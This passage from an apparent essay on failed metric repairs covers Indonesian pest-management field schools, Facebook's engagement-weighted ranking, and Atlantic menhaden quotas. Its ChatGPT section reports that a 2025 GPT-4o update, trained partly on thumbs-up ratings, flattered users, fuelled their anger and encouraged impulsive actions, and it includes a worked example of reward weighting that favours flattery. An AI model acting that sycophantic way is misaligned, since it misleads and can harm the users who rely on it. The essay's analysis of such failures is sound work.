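The repair did not last long after its funding ended in 1999. By then more than a million farmers had attended a field school, but they were only about 2 percent of the country's rice farmers and farm workers. Suharto had resigned, and later governments loosened controls on pesticide sales. The value of pesticide imports rose sixfold between 2000 and 2012.

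On Java, planthoppers infested about 24,000 hectares in 2008 and 224,000 in 2011. Thorburn blames insecticides and thinks the true figures were higher. Former programme staff had encouraged him to write its history, so he may be inclined to credit the field schools. Seed and weather also mattered. The government had been promoting hybrid rice, which is very vulnerable to planthoppers, and 2010 and 2011 were wet years. In 2012, which was drier, the government distributed resistant varieties and the infested area fell to 30,000 hectares.

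### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would rank posts to encourage "meaningful social interactions". He cited research suggesting that connecting with friends was good for wellbeing, while passively reading and watching might not be. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

Facebook's goal was wellbeing, but its new target was a points system. According to internal documents that the *Wall Street Journal* published in 2021, a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction 5, and a substantial comment 30, with adjustments for how well the people knew each other. Four furious comments could outweigh 100 likes. The documents also show that Facebook wanted to reverse a decline in comments and original posts.

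Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties were adapting to the formula. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the share of negative posts in its output from 50 to 80 percent. Data scientists warned that the approach had unhealthy side effects on politics and news. Facebook doesn't seem to have published any measurement of whether wellbeing improved.

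The company replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, which had been growing for decades. That is fair, and a party's estimate of its own behaviour is weaker evidence than an experiment. But the reply doesn't address the narrower finding that the formula rewarded angry posts.

In 2020 Facebook cut the weight of emoji reactions to 1.5 points, and that September it cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero. The *Washington Post* reported from the same leaked documents that users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and that their activity did not fall. This is the best evidence that the old weight had done harm, and it suggests that Facebook lost very little by removing it.

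In 2020 the company also stopped boosting political and health posts that its models predicted people would reshare. In 2021 it said it would give less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. In January 2025 its parent company, Meta, announced that it would reverse some of these changes by again treating political posts from accounts people follow more like other posts.

### ChatGPT and the thumbs-up

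In April 2025 a new metric weakened an existing protection in ChatGPT. OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with several reward signals, which score answers for qualities such as correctness and safety. An update to GPT-4o, then the standard model, added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model tried to please people by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions.

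A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on thumbs, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs have a weight of w and the main signal has the rest, the totals are

frank: 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering: 0.6 + 0.3w

The frank answer wins until w passes one third. Above that, training favours flattery, although nobody has changed the main signal itself.

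OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the thumbs data had probably amplified the problem but did not isolate their effect. It also suspected that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, so even a brief failure could reach many of them. Before the release, a small group of users had tried the model and liked it. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its written rules for the model discouraged it.

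OpenAI promised to add such tests and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch. When it released GPT-5 that August, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5 percent to less than 6 percent on prompts designed to provoke them. This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test, and the test doesn't measure how often flattery harms people in ordinary conversations. Many users also complained that GPT-5 was cold. Within days OpenAI restored access to GPT-4o for paying customers, and it soon made GPT-5 warmer. A company that repairs sycophancy will face this pressure repeatedly, because some users like sycophantic replies.

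### Menhaden and the fish that eat them

Menhaden are small, oily fish eaten by striped bass, ospreys and whales along the US Atlantic coast. Since 2020, the Atlantic States Marine Fisheries Commission (ASMFC), through which the coastal states manage shared fish stocks, has considered predators' needs when setting menhaden catch limits.

ASMFC (2025) defines the target as the highest menhaden fishing rate that would leave enough food for striped bass to reach their own target population. This assumes that people catch bass at the rate managers want. A higher rate, called the threshold, would leave enough food only for the lowest bass population that managers consider acceptable. The commission chose striped bass because they were the predatory fish most sensitive to menhaden fishing in its food-web model.

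The first catch limit under the new system, for 2021–2022, was 194,400 tonnes, 10 percent below the previous one. HuntingLife reports that the commission then raised the limit for 2023–2025 because the evidence at the time seemed to justify it. In 2025, scientists concluded that fewer menhaden die of natural causes than they had assumed. A smaller stock could then explain the same catches, so they lowered their estimate of the population. ASMFC's *Atlantic Menhaden* puts the 2023 fishing rate at 1.69 times the target but only 0.56 times the threshold.

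ASMFC cut the 2026 limit by 20 percent. In its announcement, it acknowledged a 100 percent probability that fishing would still exceed the target and said members were worried about the social and economic effects of a larger cut.

In November 2026 the commission considered cutting the 2027 menhaden quota by 39 percent but chose a 9 percent cut. Harrington (2026), in *Interstate fisheries commission approves menhaden quota reduction*, reports that the industry feared for the Virginia communities that process the fish, and that New England lobstermen wanted menhaden for bait. According to a campaign group's press release in On The Water's *ASMFC Cuts 2027 Menhaden Quota Just 9%* (2026), even a 50 percent chance of meeting the target required a 40 percent cut.

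| Year | Catch limit (tonnes) | Catch (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 233,550 | About 182,000 |
| 2024 | 233,550 | About 188,000 |
| 2025 | 233,550 | About 147,000 |
| 2026 | 186,840 | – |
| 2027 | 170,000 | – |
| 2028 | 155,000 | – |

The fleet could meet the 2027 and 2028 limits and still catch more than it did in 2025. The rejected proposal would have set a limit of about 114,000 tonnes, 22 percent below the 2025 catch. A separate cap on industrial fishing in Chesapeake Bay may help predators more, because the bay is an important nursery for striped bass and ospreys. The commission lowered that cap from 51,000 tonnes to about 37,000 for 2027.

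There is no good evidence yet that the predators have benefited. ASMFC (2024) estimated that spawning female striped bass weighed 191 million pounds in total in 2023, below both the minimum of 197 million and the target of 247 million. ASMFC (2026) still classed the stock as overfished in July 2026. But this doesn't show that the menhaden limits are useless, because striped bass have other problems that more menhaden might not be enough to overcome. Chesapeake Bay Magazine's *Coastwide fishery managers push forward tighter 2026 rockfish limits* describes years of overfishing and six consecutive years of poor reproduction in Maryland waters, which scientists can't explain.

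### Signs that a repair is failing

A repair may fail when its new metric is itself a proxy. Facebook used comments as a proxy for wellbeing, and OpenAI used thumbs ratings as a proxy for helpfulness. Striped bass are a more defensible proxy, but the model behind the menhaden limits includes only four predators, all of them fish. Harrington reports steep falls in the number of osprey chicks surviving to adulthood in New York and along the coast. Nobody has shown that menhaden fishing caused this, but tracking bass would not reveal it if it had. Anyone judging a repair should therefore check something the repair does not optimize, such as osprey chick survival.

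The new metric may also carry too little weight. A simple test is whether it has changed any decision. In a 2020 memo reported by the *Wall Street Journal*, a Facebook manager told colleagues that the company would not extend the change to reshared posts if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions, which put protecting the proxy first. At OpenAI, some expert testers felt that the April model was slightly off, but the company launched it because the users who tried it had responded well.

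Finally, a repair can fail because no one is responsible for it. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that each task should be one person's responsibility, and that hard-to-measure tasks and easily measured ones should go to different people. Otherwise, the easily measured work draws effort away from the rest.

Indonesia began roughly this way. It ran the first field schools from its national planning agency because the agriculture ministry had close ties to pesticide companies. When the programme expanded in the 1990s, it moved to the ministry, which had rice production targets. The ministry later promoted its own "field schools", four two-hour sessions that introduced farmers to particular techniques and products. In 2012, the province of East Java had funding for just over 200 field schools on pest management and a target of about 20,000 of the ministry's new kind.
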